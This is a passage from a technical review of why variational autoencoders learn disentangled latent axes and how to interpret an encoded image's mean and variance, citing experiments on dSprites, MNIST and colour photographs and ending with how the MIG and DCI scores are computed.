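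Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a decoder that turns (x, y) into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The columns of its matrix have squared lengths 50 and 3. For a fixed budget of precision, the smallest possible error from noise is 24.5 in arbitrary units, and rotating the axes by 45° raises it to 52.4. The x and y axes are not quite the best, because their columns are not exactly perpendicular, and turning them by about 5° would reduce the error to 23.2. If x and y were the generative factors, the objective would favour axes slightly off the true ones.

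If the two stretches are equal, the cost is the same at every angle. For squared stretches of 4 and 4, it is 1.386 nats. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to this case. They have the same range, and moving a white square with sides of 10 pixels one pixel to the right turns 10 pixels white and 10 black, as does moving it one pixel down. The calculation therefore gives no reason to favor horizontal and vertical axes over two diagonals.

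Rolínek and colleagues tested such a tie by training linear β-VAEs on a flat square of points in three-dimensional space. When the sides were equal, the latent axes came out at arbitrary angles in different runs, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51 out of 1. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. Positions along the two sides were statistically independent in every version, while positions along the diagonals of the equal-sided square were not, so independence alone was not enough to determine the axes.

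### Why the diagonal covariance matters

*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) proved that rotating the latent space does not change the β-VAE objective if the encoder can use any Gaussian distribution, including one whose noise is correlated between dimensions. This does not contradict the calculation above, because the usual encoder has a diagonal covariance, so its noise is independent between dimensions.

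In the example, rotating the best noise by 45° gives a variance of 0.00625 in each dimension and a correlation of magnitude 0.6. An unrestricted encoder can produce this noise, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the objective stays the same. A diagonal encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so the best it can do is independent noise with a variance of 0.004 in each dimension. The KL divergence from this independent distribution to the correlated one is 0.223 nats, which equals the extra loss in the table.

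Mathieu and colleagues also show that, after rescaling the codes, a β-VAE is an ordinary VAE with an added reward for spreading out the encoder's noise. The reward depends only on the volume of the noise distribution, which rotation does not change. β therefore cannot determine the axes by itself, though they acknowledge that it can strengthen a preference created by the diagonal covariance. In their experiments on dSprites, raising β with a standard Gaussian prior did not improve disentanglement, but giving the prior a different variance in each dimension did. A dimension with a wider prior can spread images further apart relative to the noise, so it tends to encode something important for reconstruction. Mathieu and colleagues add that this does not make it a true factor.

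If the diagonal covariance sets the axes, removing it should make disentanglement worse. Rolínek and colleagues replaced it with a full covariance. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the whole Gaussian with a more flexible distribution produced by a normalizing flow, a type of invertible neural network. They tested it on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of images of simple three-dimensional objects. The two teams used different scores, but higher is better in both.

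| Experiment | Diagonal Gaussian encoder | Less restricted encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Simon and colleagues, 3DShapes | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The experiment by Rolínek and colleagues is a cleaner test than the one with a flow, because a flow changes the shape of the encoder distribution as well as its correlations. Their decoder columns also became much less orthogonal, almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder. But even the diagonal β-VAE scored only 0.33 on dSprites, so the mechanism falls well short of full disentanglement on that dataset.

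Simon and colleagues use flows to challenge another explanation, that VAEs disentangle because their objective penalizes total correlation. A normalizing flow can also be a complete model of the data, mapping each item to a code without noise. Training pulls these codes towards a standard Gaussian, and the mismatch is the sum of the total correlation and each dimension's distance from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. Flows therefore have the same penalty on total correlation as VAEs, yet ordinary flows generally do not disentangle. Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on artificial data whose factors had orthogonal effects. The ordinary flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors, while flows with an added penalty for non-orthogonal columns often recovered them almost perfectly.

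This rules out the total correlation penalty as a sufficient cause, but it may still help when orthogonality is present. In the same comparison on dSprites, FactorVAE and the model of Chen and colleagues, which both penalize total correlation more heavily, averaged 0.25 and 0.30, compared with 0.19 for the β-VAE. The scores varied enough between runs that the three ranges overlapped.

### Directions of large pixel change

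Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a data set varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, sets out why a VAE with linear networks finds the same directions. All the best-fitting decoders are rotations of one another. If R is the rotation and Λ lists the variances of the data along the principal components, the encoder's ideal covariance is approximately

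s² Rᵀ Λ⁻¹ R

When the variances all differ, this matrix is diagonal only if R just reorders the axes or flips their signs. The latent variables of a linear VAE are then the principal components. According to Rolínek and colleagues, a VAE with nonlinear networks does something similar around each image, and the principal directions can differ from one image to another.

The columns of the Jacobian contain only changes in pixel values, regardless of what those changes mean, so a shift in lighting that slightly alters every pixel can have a longer column than a smile. A small visual change can still have its own axis if it changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others. Two concepts are harder to give separate axes when they change the same pixels.

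Suppose that smiling and opening the mouth vary independently in a set of faces. Each changes the image by one unit, but the changes overlap, and the inner product of their columns is 0.6. With one axis for each concept, the loss term is ½(ln 1 + ln 1) = 0. Turning the axes by 45° gives one axis along which the smile widens as the mouth opens, and another along which the smile widens as the mouth closes. Their squared column lengths are 1.6 and 0.4, so the loss term falls to ½ ln 0.64, or −0.223 nats. The objective therefore favours the two blends over the two concepts, even though the concepts vary independently.

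This is an instance of a general linear example that *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) takes from Stühmer and colleagues. When the true factors have overlapping effects, the uncertainty about them given the data is correlated. In the face example, some of the change around the mouth could be due to either concept, so a higher estimate for one goes with a lower estimate for the other. A diagonal encoder cannot represent this correlation, so a rotated model with uncorrelated uncertainty scores better on the objective, even if the original model generated the data.

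Changing how the objective measures reconstruction error can also change the principal directions. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that VAEs disentangle because distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correlate with the factors researchers chose, and not because of the regularisation term or special algorithmic choices. That claim is too strong, since changing only the encoder's covariance made a large difference on dSprites. The two explanations are more compatible than the paper suggests, because the reconstruction loss determines how long the columns are, and the diagonal covariance makes their lengths matter for the choice of axes.

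### Colour as a test on photographs

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data, but Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, studied natural images, whose colours have well-known principal directions. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9 and each value had a variance of 1, brightness, the direction in which all three rise together, would have a variance of 2.8, and every direction perpendicular to it would have a variance of 0.1. In real photographs the variances perpendicular to brightness are unequal, which singles out two colour axes, one from red to green and the other from blue to yellow.

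The latent code of these VAEs is a stack of grids, called channels, with one value for each region of the image. Santamaria and colleagues added a constant to one channel at a time and decoded the result. In a VAE with three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opposing pairs of colours, as the principal-component account predicts. But a plain autoencoder with three channels gave the same result. It has no encoder noise, and its objective does not change when the latent axes are rotated, so something else must have aligned them. The same cause could have aligned the VAE's axes, so the three-channel result is weak evidence for the noise explanation.

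In the VAEs of image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which have between 4 and 32 channels, changing a single channel usually shifted the image along a mixture of colour directions, and several channels could have similar effects. Large shifts also began to alter edges and textures. Mixed channels are to be expected, because these VAEs use a β of around one millionth, and Rolínek and colleagues found that the push towards orthogonality becomes negligible when β is too small. Santamaria and colleagues could still recover brightness and the two colour axes by applying a form of PCA to the channels' effects on colour, so the models had learned these directions without giving each one its own channel.

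The three directions also match the main axes of early human colour vision. Santamaria and colleagues explain the match by citing a theory that an efficient visual system should remove the correlations in its input, which leads to the same axes. These directions of large variation are meaningful to people, possibly because human vision adapted to the same statistics. There is no comparable reason to expect a match for concepts such as age or hair style.

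### Curved decoders

The basic derivation replaces the nonlinear decoder with a linear approximation around each image. Later analyses that tried to remove this simplification reached different conclusions about what becomes orthogonal and whether orthogonality is enough.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied nonlinear VAEs as the decoder's pixel variance s² approaches zero. They first proved that the best encoder's mean then approaches the exact inverse of the decoder. With a standard Gaussian prior, the best noise variance approaches 1/(1 + ‖cᵢ‖²/s²), which is almost the same as s²/‖cᵢ‖² when s² is small. For a decoder with as many outputs as latent dimensions, the training objective approaches

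log p(x) − [ Σ ln ‖cᵢ‖ − ln |det J| ]

The first term measures how well the model fits the data, and the bracketed term is zero only if the columns are orthogonal. In the two-dimensional example with axes at 45°, the bracketed term equals ln 2.5 − ln 2, which is again 0.223. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed the formula by fixing a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and training only the encoder. As they reduced the pixel variance, the objective approached this expression rather than the plain log-likelihood.

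The term in brackets comes from independent mechanism analysis, which proposes that each factor should influence the data in its own way, whatever the factors' statistics. Mathematically, this means that the decoder's columns are orthogonal. If the true process has this property, a VAE's preference for orthogonal columns can help it find the true factors, though Reizinger and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for every such process. In an experiment on images of simple shapes, their best model recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour, and its latent variables had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with the true values. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because of its symmetries. They also gave the VAE a non-Gaussian prior of the same type as the distribution of the true factors. Such a prior changes when the latent axes are rotated, which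 may have helped the model separate horizontal from vertical position.

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem requires as many latent dimensions as pixels, which is not how people use VAEs. In practice, it is also often unclear whether the pixel variance is small enough. They suspect that they succeeded partly because their data sets happened to have factors with orthogonal effects.

In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024) object to treating the decoder as linear, even around a single image. They model it locally as a matrix M followed by a nonlinear function, and argue that training makes the columns of M orthogonal. The nonlinear function can bend these directions, so the resulting changes to the image need not be orthogonal. This conclusion is weaker than that of Rolínek and colleagues because it concerns M, which is part of an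 approximation, rather than the pixel changes a person sees in a traversal.

Bhowal and colleagues compared how well the two approximations predicted the effect of encoder noise in three types of VAE on four data sets. Their nonlinear approximation had a lower error than the linear one in all 12 cases, but never by much more than 0.05, with errors between 0.45 and 0.80. For an ordinary VAE on dSprites, the error fell from 0.668 to 0.664. Some advantage is unsurprising, since a nonlinear function can fit more patterns than a linear one. Bhowal and colleagues describe the exact alignment of the latent space as an open question.

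Allen avoids the approximation with an exact equation for the best encoder covariance Σ:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[ JᵀJ − (x − Dec(z))ᵀH ]

The matrix JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. H contains the decoder's second derivatives, which describe its curvature. E is an average over the codes that the encoder assigns to the image. A diagonal encoder favours decoders for which the whole average is diagonal. The columns can still be non-orthogonal at a particular code, because the curvature term or the other codes could cancel the off-diagonal entries. Allen therefore also assumes that both terms are diagonal at every code near the mean.

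Allen also proves that orthogonal columns are not sufficient for disentanglement, which he defines as splitting the distribution of decoded images into independent parts, each controlled by one latent dimension. Disentanglement also requires that the stretch of each dimension not depend on the values of the others. For example, a decoder could place a dot using its distance r from the centre and its angle. Changing r moves the dot perpendicular to the direction it moves when the angle changes, so the columns are orthogonal. But a one-degree turn moves the dot twice as far at r = 2 as at r = 1, so the stretch of the angle depends on r.

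By this strict standard, horizontal position and size in images of squares would not count as disentangled either. Moving a square of side 20 by one pixel changes twice as many pixels as moving one of side 10, so the stretch of position depends on size. Most people would still be happy to read such a code. Allen's analysis also leaves out points where two stretches are equal, where the choice between horizontal and diagonal axes is undetermined.

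### Orthogonality as a definition of a concept

Simon and colleagues go further and propose that part of what makes things concepts is that their effects are orthogonal, a property they call functional orthogonality. One advantage of this definition is that concepts no longer have to be statistically independent.

If the factors are not assumed to be independent, orthogonality alone does not determine them. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Both pairs have orthogonal effects. To choose between the pairs, Simon and colleagues require every combination of values to be possible. On a rectangular field, the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so only the horizontal and vertical coordinates qualify. With this requirement, they prove that the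 factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. The proof also assumes that any effect of changing several factors together is at least partly present when they change one at a time.

On a round field, the same reasoning would favour distance and angle instead. Every angle is compatible with every distance up to the edge, except at the centre, where the angle has no meaning. In contrast, a ball at the far right can have only one vertical position. The better pair therefore depends on the shape of the field, although people can talk about "left" and "near the middle" on either field.

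The definition also excludes pairs of concepts that people distinguish easily, such as a smile and an open mouth, because both change the same part of the image. Simon and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, factors with orthogonal effects can be recovered. Whether human concepts usually have such effects is an empirical question.

### The preference for simple posteriors

Correlated uncertainty is only one thing that a diagonal Gaussian encoder cannot represent. For any VAE with β = 1, the objective for an image x equals

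log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced the image according to the decoder. If two decoders fit the data equally well, the objective favours the one whose true posteriors are easier for the encoder to imitate. Yacoby and colleagues show that this can rule out the decoder that actually produced the data.

In the simplest nonlinear example, a hidden number z is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the observation is |z| plus a little noise. An observation of 1.4 could come from z = 1.4 or z = −1.4, so the true posterior has two separate peaks. A Gaussian encoder can cover only one of them well, which leaves the evidence lower bound about ln 2 (0.693) nats below the log-likelihood.

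Another decoder avoids almost all of this penalty. It maps −1 to 0.20, 0 to 0.67 and 1 to 1.41, along a smooth curve that always rises. Its outputs have the same distribution as |z|, but each output comes from only one code. Yacoby and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, starting five runs from the true model and five from random values, and kept the run with the best objective. For this example, that run produced single-peaked posteriors and still fitted the data well, so starting from the true model did not guarantee that training would keep it.

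They give an example from medicine. Suppose z stands for a patient's underlying condition, x stands for the symptoms, and two different conditions cause the same symptoms. The true model has two separate regions of codes for these patients. A VAE tends to learn a model that puts all these patients in one region, so its latent variable cannot represent which condition a patient might have.

A more flexible encoder could represent both peaks and remove the penalty on the true model. But the alternative decoder would still fit the data equally well, so chance would determine which of the two a training run produced.

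## What the code of a single data point says, and what sampling adds

Even when the axes of a trained VAE are settled, the code of a single image is hard to read, because encoding the image twice and drawing a sample each time gives two different codes. The image in the earlier example got the code (1.25, −1.24) on one pass and (1.12, 0.91) on the next, and neither is a mistake. *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) describes a VAE as having "no fixed codeword" for an input. If every code is the result of a random draw, it seems that none of them can be the encoding, and that nobody should try to interpret one.

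Sampled codes change with each draw, but the means (1.2, 0.03) and standard deviations (0.1, 0.98) that the encoder outputs stay the same unless somebody retrains the network, so a reader can record those instead. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) write each sampled code as the sum of the mean code, which should hold the information needed to rebuild the image, and noise that should not affect the image's content. Someone who has only sampled codes can estimate the mean by averaging them, since the average of 100 draws has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single draw.

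Repeated sampling therefore does not prevent us from reading a code. But the sampling noise was present throughout training, and it still affects what we can learn from the mean code.

### Why the mean is not enough

Suppose that one latent dimension follows size, and that two images have means of 0.5 and 0.8 on it. Judging by the means, the second shape is larger. If σ is 0.1 for both images and we draw one sample from each, the samples come out in the opposite order about 2% of the time. If σ is 0.6, this happens about 36% of the time, but a table of mean codes would not show the difference. The difference between the two samples has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √2 · σ, which is 0.14 when σ is 0.1 and 0.85 when σ is 0.6.

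Whether the 36% is a reason to doubt that the second shape is larger depends on why σ is 0.6. The images might be so blurred that several sizes would fit them. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives this explanation, which is the standard reading of an encoder distribution. But σ can also be large for a sharp image, because the KL term penalizes precision, and training reduces precision that doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

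Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derived a version of the earlier formula for the best noise variance that includes β, using a quadratic approximation around the mean code. For one dimension and Gaussian pixels, it becomes

σ² = 1 / (1 + ‖c‖²/(βs²))

where ‖c‖ is again the dimension's stretch and s² is the decoder's pixel variance. If ‖c‖²/s² is 99, then σ is 0.1 for β = 1. With the same decoder and the same image, σ rises to 0.20 for β = 4 and to 0.60 for β = 56. The shape's size is no less clear in the image than before, yet the order of the two samples now reverses in 36% of draws instead of 2%.

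The same thing holds without the approximation. For any β, the best unrestricted encoder distribution is proportional to

p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β)

Bayes' rule has no exponent, so the result is the true posterior only when β = 1. With β = 4, the encoder has to give the evidence in the pixels a quarter of its actual weight.

Setting β to 1 does not remove the problem if s² is arbitrary, because β and s² appear together in the formula. Reizinger and colleagues note that the two have similar, though not identical, effects on training. Many people never choose s² explicitly and only set a weight on the KL term. *ELVAE* (Wang, 2026) used the same weight for two models of 784-pixel images and calculated the pixel variance it implied. The variance was 0.0245 with eight latent dimensions and 0.0123 with 16, and the two values differ because the loss averaged the KL term over dimensions.

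The total information in a code also does not determine how precise each dimension is. For example, standard deviations of (0.1, 0.98) and (0.254, 0.254) add the same amount to the KL term, but only the first pair has a dimension that is nearly pure noise. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) makes this point in general terms and argues that the choice of reconstruction loss can directly shape how precision is distributed across dimensions.

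Researchers have used σ both as a measure of confidence and as a measure of importance. *UP-dROM* (2025), which presents a model of unsteady fluid flow, treats a narrow encoder distribution as a sign of confidence, and decodes many samples to report how much the predicted flows differ. *Interpretable representation learning of quantum data enabled by probabilistic variational autoencoders* (2025) uses σ to judge which latent dimensions matter in each phase of a quantum system. One dimension had a small σ near two of the phases, and the paper infers that it encodes features of those phases. Kumar and Poole's formula supports this second use fairly directly, since a small σ means the decoder's output depends strongly on the dimension. Using σ as a measure of confidence requires evidence that σ rises when an image is less informative.

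### Does σ rise when an image is unclear?

Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, tested this by progressively lowering the contrast of images, which makes their content harder to distinguish from pixel noise. They measured uncertainty as the average of σ over the latent dimensions. As contrast falls, σ should rise, and at zero contrast it should equal the standard deviation of the prior. In a VAE trained on patches of natural scenes, the means moved towards the prior's mean as contrast fell, as expected, but σ did not rise.

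When chest X-rays were blurred or given pixel noise until the original image was unrecognisable, the average σ stayed low and almost constant. A VAE trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also showed no extra uncertainty for images with shuffled pixels or images from other data sets. Drawing more samples per image during training did not correct the problem on natural scenes.

They also gradually blended one digit into another for each of the 45 possible pairs, and the average σ peaked in the middle of the blend for only 14 of them. This result is less damaging than the one for X-rays. People see a blend of 0 and 1 as ambiguous because they sort digits into classes, but a VAE is trained without labels and might encode the blend quite accurately as two faint, overlapping digits.

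Part of the explanation may lie in the model rather than in a badly trained encoder. In Kumar and Poole's formula, an image can affect σ only through the decoder's columns at its mean code. If the decoder is linear, the columns are the same everywhere, so the correct σ is the same for a sharp image, a blurred one and a blank one. Catoni and colleagues used a linear decoder for the natural scenes, though their prior differed from the one the formula assumes. Their other decoders were nonlinear, so σ could in principle have changed. However, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) describes a VAE's encoder variance as typically stable across inputs.

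Catoni and colleagues added one latent variable that multiplies the decoder's whole output. When this variable is close to zero, the others have almost no effect on the image, so their σ returns to the prior's value. With this change, σ rose for corrupted X-rays and peaked in the middle for 44 of the 45 pairs of digits. An encoder distribution can therefore track uncertainty if the model has a way to represent an uninformative image, but the standard design does not guarantee this.

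Wang tested whether the encoder variance σ² could predict which images a VAE would decode badly. He decoded the mean codes of 10,000 test images and used a separate classifier to check whether each result still looked like the right class. When one failure and one success were picked at random, the failure had the larger variance 56.3% of the time on MNIST and 52.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Guessing would give 50%. Reconstruction error, which needs no probabilistic encoder, predicted failures better, at 64.5% and 61.7%. The test is rough because the classifiers also make mistakes on real images, but it gives little reason to use σ to predict which images will decode badly.

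Wang argues that a single variance mixes uncertainty about where the centre of the code should be with variation around a given centre. ELVAE's encoder therefore produces four numbers per dimension, which give a separate variance for each. However, the reconstructions depend on only three combinations of the four numbers, so the prior has to determine how the variance is split between the two. ELVAE's measure of uncertainty about the centre predicted bad decodings less well than the ordinary VAE's variance, and on Fashion-MNIST it tended to be slightly lower for bad decodings, when it should have been higher.

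### What the decoder learns from noisy codes

During training, the decoder receives only sampled codes. As Leeb and colleagues explain, it has to reconstruct the same image from every code sampled for that image, so it learns to ignore small shifts from the mean. Where the distributions of two images overlap, it cannot reconstruct both perfectly.

If the decoder is flexible enough and training penalizes squared pixel error, the decoder's best output at a code z is a weighted average of the training images. Each image's weight is proportional to the density its encoder distribution assigns to z. If the two images with means 0.5 and 0.8 were the whole data set, how much each contributed to the output would depend on σ.

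| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired draws in the opposite order | 2% | 36% |
| Correct guesses of the image from one sampled code | 93% | 60% |
| Weight of the first image when decoding its own mean, 0.5 | 99% | 53% |

With σ = 0.6, decoding the first image's mean code gives a nearly even blend of both images. This step involves no randomness, so the blend is the same every time. Using the mean code avoids sampling noise, but the decoder cannot restore distinctions that the noise obscured during training.

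Decoding the mean also differs from averaging the decoded samples unless the decoder is linear. Suppose a decoder draws a sharp dot 10z pixels to the right of the centre, and an image's code has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.6. The decoded mean shows one dot 5 pixels to the right. Each decoded sample also shows one dot, and about two thirds of these dots fall between 1 pixel left and 11 pixels right of the centre, so the average of the samples is a faint horizontal smear. To a second-order approximation, the two pictures differ by half of σ² times the decoder's curvature, so the difference is small for dimensions with a small σ and can be large for those with a large σ.

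Camuto and colleagues offer a way to measure how well the decoded mean represents the samples. They look for a distance r such that more than half of the decoded samples lie within r of the decoded mean. If r is large compared with the difference between two images a person wants to tell apart, showing only the decoded mean makes the code look more precise than it is.

A mean code can also be unlike almost every code the decoder received during training. In a VAE with 40 passive dimensions, for example, the mean code is close to zero in all 40, while a sampled code typically lies about 6.3 units away from it. This difference does no harm as long as those dimensions don't affect the decoder's output.

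### Too little overlap and too much

Less overlap makes images easier to tell apart, but Mathieu and colleagues explain why it doesn't always make the code easier to interpret. If σ were 0.0001, a VAE could place 1,000 images along one dimension in any order, with wide gaps between them, and a flexible decoder could learn which image belongs at each position, as in a lookup table. A value of 0.37 might then identify an image perfectly while the images at 0.36 and 0.38 had nothing in common with it, so a higher or lower value would not indicate more or less of any feature.

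Noise increases the reconstruction error of this arrangement. When the distributions of neighbouring images overlap, the decoder sometimes produces a neighbour's image instead, and the error is smaller if the two images look alike. Training therefore tends to place similar images close together. The noise behind the complaint about repeated sampling is part of why distances in the code can be meaningful, and it also helps select the axes.

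If the codes overlap too much, a code no longer identifies its image. When the codes across a data set follow a Gaussian with variance 1, and σ is the same for every image, one dimension carries ln(1/σ) nats. For σ = 0.1 this is 2.3 nats, enough to distinguish about ten levels of size. For σ = 0.6 it is 0.51 nats, too little to distinguish even two levels reliably.

Mathieu and colleagues saw the effect when they trained VAEs on points arranged in a pinwheel, with a prior made of four clusters. Raising β widened the encoder distributions until the code of a point lost its meaning. They say that the right amount of overlap depends on the size of the data set and the noise in the process behind it, and they found overlap surprisingly hard to define in general. Overlap can also vary within one model, as it does in mixed dimensions, so a reader has to check σ for the image in question and not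 only the average σ. Clapham and colleagues add that, under strong regularisation, some dimensions do not fit the definitions of active, passive or mixed.

### How far the encoder is from the true posterior

So far, we have assumed that the encoder produces the best available distribution for each image. A real encoder falls short of that for two reasons. It can only produce certain kinds of distribution, usually Gaussians with independent noise in each dimension, and it must use the same weights for every image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured these two sources of error separately in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The approximation gap is the loss that remains even with the best possible Gaussian for each image. The amortization gap is the extra loss from using the encoder's Gaussian instead.

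To find the best Gaussian for an image, they started from the prior and adjusted the mean and variance by gradient steps until the training objective stopped improving. They did this for 1,000 training images from MNIST, 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST, and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All the models had 50 latent dimensions.

| Data set | Approximation gap (nats per image) | Amortization gap (nats per image) |
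|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap matters more to someone reading a code, because it can come from a misplaced mean. In a small VAE with two latent dimensions, Cremer and colleagues show an image for which the encoder's Gaussian and the true posterior hardly overlap.

A gap in nats can be converted into a rough distance between the encoder's mean and the true one. If the true posterior were Gaussian and the encoder's only error were a shift of the mean by δ, the gap would be δ²/(2σ²). On MNIST, 1.34 nats would then mean a shift of 1.6σ in a single dimension, or 0.23σ in each of the 50 dimensions. For the colour photographs, the shift would be 1.2σ in every dimension. Errors in the encoder's variances could account for some of the gap, so these figures only indicate its scale. A larger encoder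 reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09 nats. These results are for training images, however, and Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit, which makes their codes less accurate for new images.

The approximation gap includes the error from ignoring correlations. In the earlier face example, the columns for smiling and opening the mouth had an inner product of 0.6. Suppose a VAE had one latent variable for each, and s² were 0.01. In the true posterior, each variable has a standard deviation of about 0.125, and the correlation between them is −0.6. The best diagonal Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each and no correlation. The standard deviation of the difference between the two variables is then 0.14 under the diagonal Gaussian, but the correct value is 0.22. A reader who used the diagonal Gaussian to decide whether the smile or the open mouth was more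 pronounced would be too confident.

Cremer and colleagues also measured how strongly training favours posteriors that the encoder can imitate. On MNIST, the bound computed with the best Gaussian for each image fell short of the log-likelihood by 1.43 nats after training with a Gaussian encoder, and by 24.6 nats after training with a more flexible one. Adding hidden layers to the decoder also made the true posteriors more Gaussian. A small gap therefore means that the encoder matches the decoder well, but it does not show that the decoder represents the real uncertainty.

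### Encoding the decoded image

A simple check on a code is to decode it, encode the result, and see whether the same code comes back. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that it may not. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit with an ordinary VAE, the picture gradually drifted from the original. They attribute this to the training objective, which constrains the encoder only on the training images. A decoded image is almost never identical to a training image, so even a perfect score on the objective does not determine what code the encoder will give it.

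However, some drift is normal. In a VAE with one latent dimension, a linear decoder, β = 1 and an exact encoder, decoding z without pixel noise and encoding the result gives a mean of (1 − σ²)z, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. For σ = 0.1, a code of 0.8 comes back as 0.79. For σ = 0.6, it comes back as 0.51, and after a second round trip as 0.33. Drift is evidence that the encoder and decoder do not match only if it is larger than exact inference would produce. Cemgil and colleagues prove that the code should come back unchanged as the decoder's noise approaches zero, provided that the encoder is exact and no two codes decode to the same image.

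Leeb and colleagues use the round trip to study the dimensions of a trained VAE. They replace one latent value with a random one, decode and re-encode the code before and after the change, and measure how far each dimension moves. The changed dimension scores 0 if the encoder cannot detect the change and 1 if the encoder recovers it completely. Other dimensions may move too. For example, if two dimensions together represent an angle, changing one can move the other, and a person should read them as a pair. The method depends on accurate reconstructions and on a decoder that filters out most of the noise. A large discrepancy after the round trip can also mean that the code lies in a region where the encoder does not map the decoder's images back to the codes that produced them.

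Altering the image itself can also move the mean code. Sinha and Dieng (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders*, rotated, shifted and rescaled several MNIST digits, and a VAE placed the altered versions in different parts of the latent space from the originals, even when the training data included altered images. They call this an inconsistency because the changes don't affect which digit the image shows.

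If a code changes when the image is altered, that may be a fault for someone who wants to know which digit the image shows. But a disentangled code for dSprites has to change when the shape moves, since position is one of the factors it should represent. There, the change is a fault only if it occurs in a dimension whose supposed meaning did not change. The change also need not hide the digit, since a simple linear classifier could identify it from the ordinary VAE's codes with 98.5% accuracy. Sinha and Dieng raised the accuracy to 99.4% by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the code distributions of the original and altered images. Such a penalty would work against a latent variable for position. Its strength depends on σ as well as on the means. Shifting the mean from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a divergence of 4.5 nats when σ is 0.1, but only 0.125 nats when σ is 0.6.

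Camuto and colleagues searched for small alterations to an image that people would barely notice but that would change its reconstruction as much as possible, using 25 images for each VAE. The reconstructions changed mostly because the mean code moved, and little because σ changed. The mean code of an altered image can therefore be badly wrong without any increase in σ to reveal it.

### Describing one encoded image

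A careful description of an encoded image specifies the trained network, its β and its assumed pixel variance, since σ cannot be interpreted without them. For each dimension discussed, it includes both the mean and σ, along with the range of means across the data set. It also includes the decoder's outputs over the likely range of codes, and the result of checking whether decoding the code and encoding the output returns roughly the same code.

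For the image with means (1.2, 0.03) and standard deviations (0.1, 0.98), such a statement might read as follows, with invented results for the decoded images and the round trip:

"In this network, trained with β = 1 and a pixel variance of 0.01, the image has a mean of 1.2 and a σ of 0.1 on dimension 1. Means on this dimension run from about −2 to 2 across the data set. With dimension 2 held at its mean, values between 1.0 and 1.4 on dimension 1 decode to the same shape in the same place, at slightly different sizes. If we drew one sample for this image and one for another image with a mean of 1.3 and the same σ, the other image's sample would be lower 24% of the time, so the code does not clearly separate the two. Decoding the mean and encoding the result gives 1.19. Dimension 2 is almost pure noise for this image, so we do not interpret it. We have not tested whether σ rises for blurred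 images, so we do not treat it as a measure of confidence."

The statement does not call dimension 1 "size", because that would require evidence from many other images.

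## Controlled experiments on random seeds, data sets and scoring measures

With synthetic data sets, a program can compare the known factors of thousands of images with the images' mean codes and reduce the comparison to one score. Researchers have used such scores to measure how much disentanglement depends on the training method, on the data and on chance.

### How two common scores work

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). Another common score is the disentanglement part of DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

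MIG considers one factor at a time. It takes the information that the best latent dimension carries about the factor, subtracts the information in the second-best dimension, and divides by the factor's entropy H, which is all the information there is to carry:

gap = (I_best − I_second) / H

MIG is the average gap over all the factors.

DCI considers one latent dimension at a time. A predictor, often a set of decision trees, learns to guess each factor from the code, and the calculation records how much the predictor relied on each dimension. Dividing a dimension's amounts by their sum gives its shares p₁, p₂, …, p_K for the K factors. The dimension's score is

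1 + Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

which is 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. The final score is an average that gives more weight to the dimensions on which the predictor relied most.

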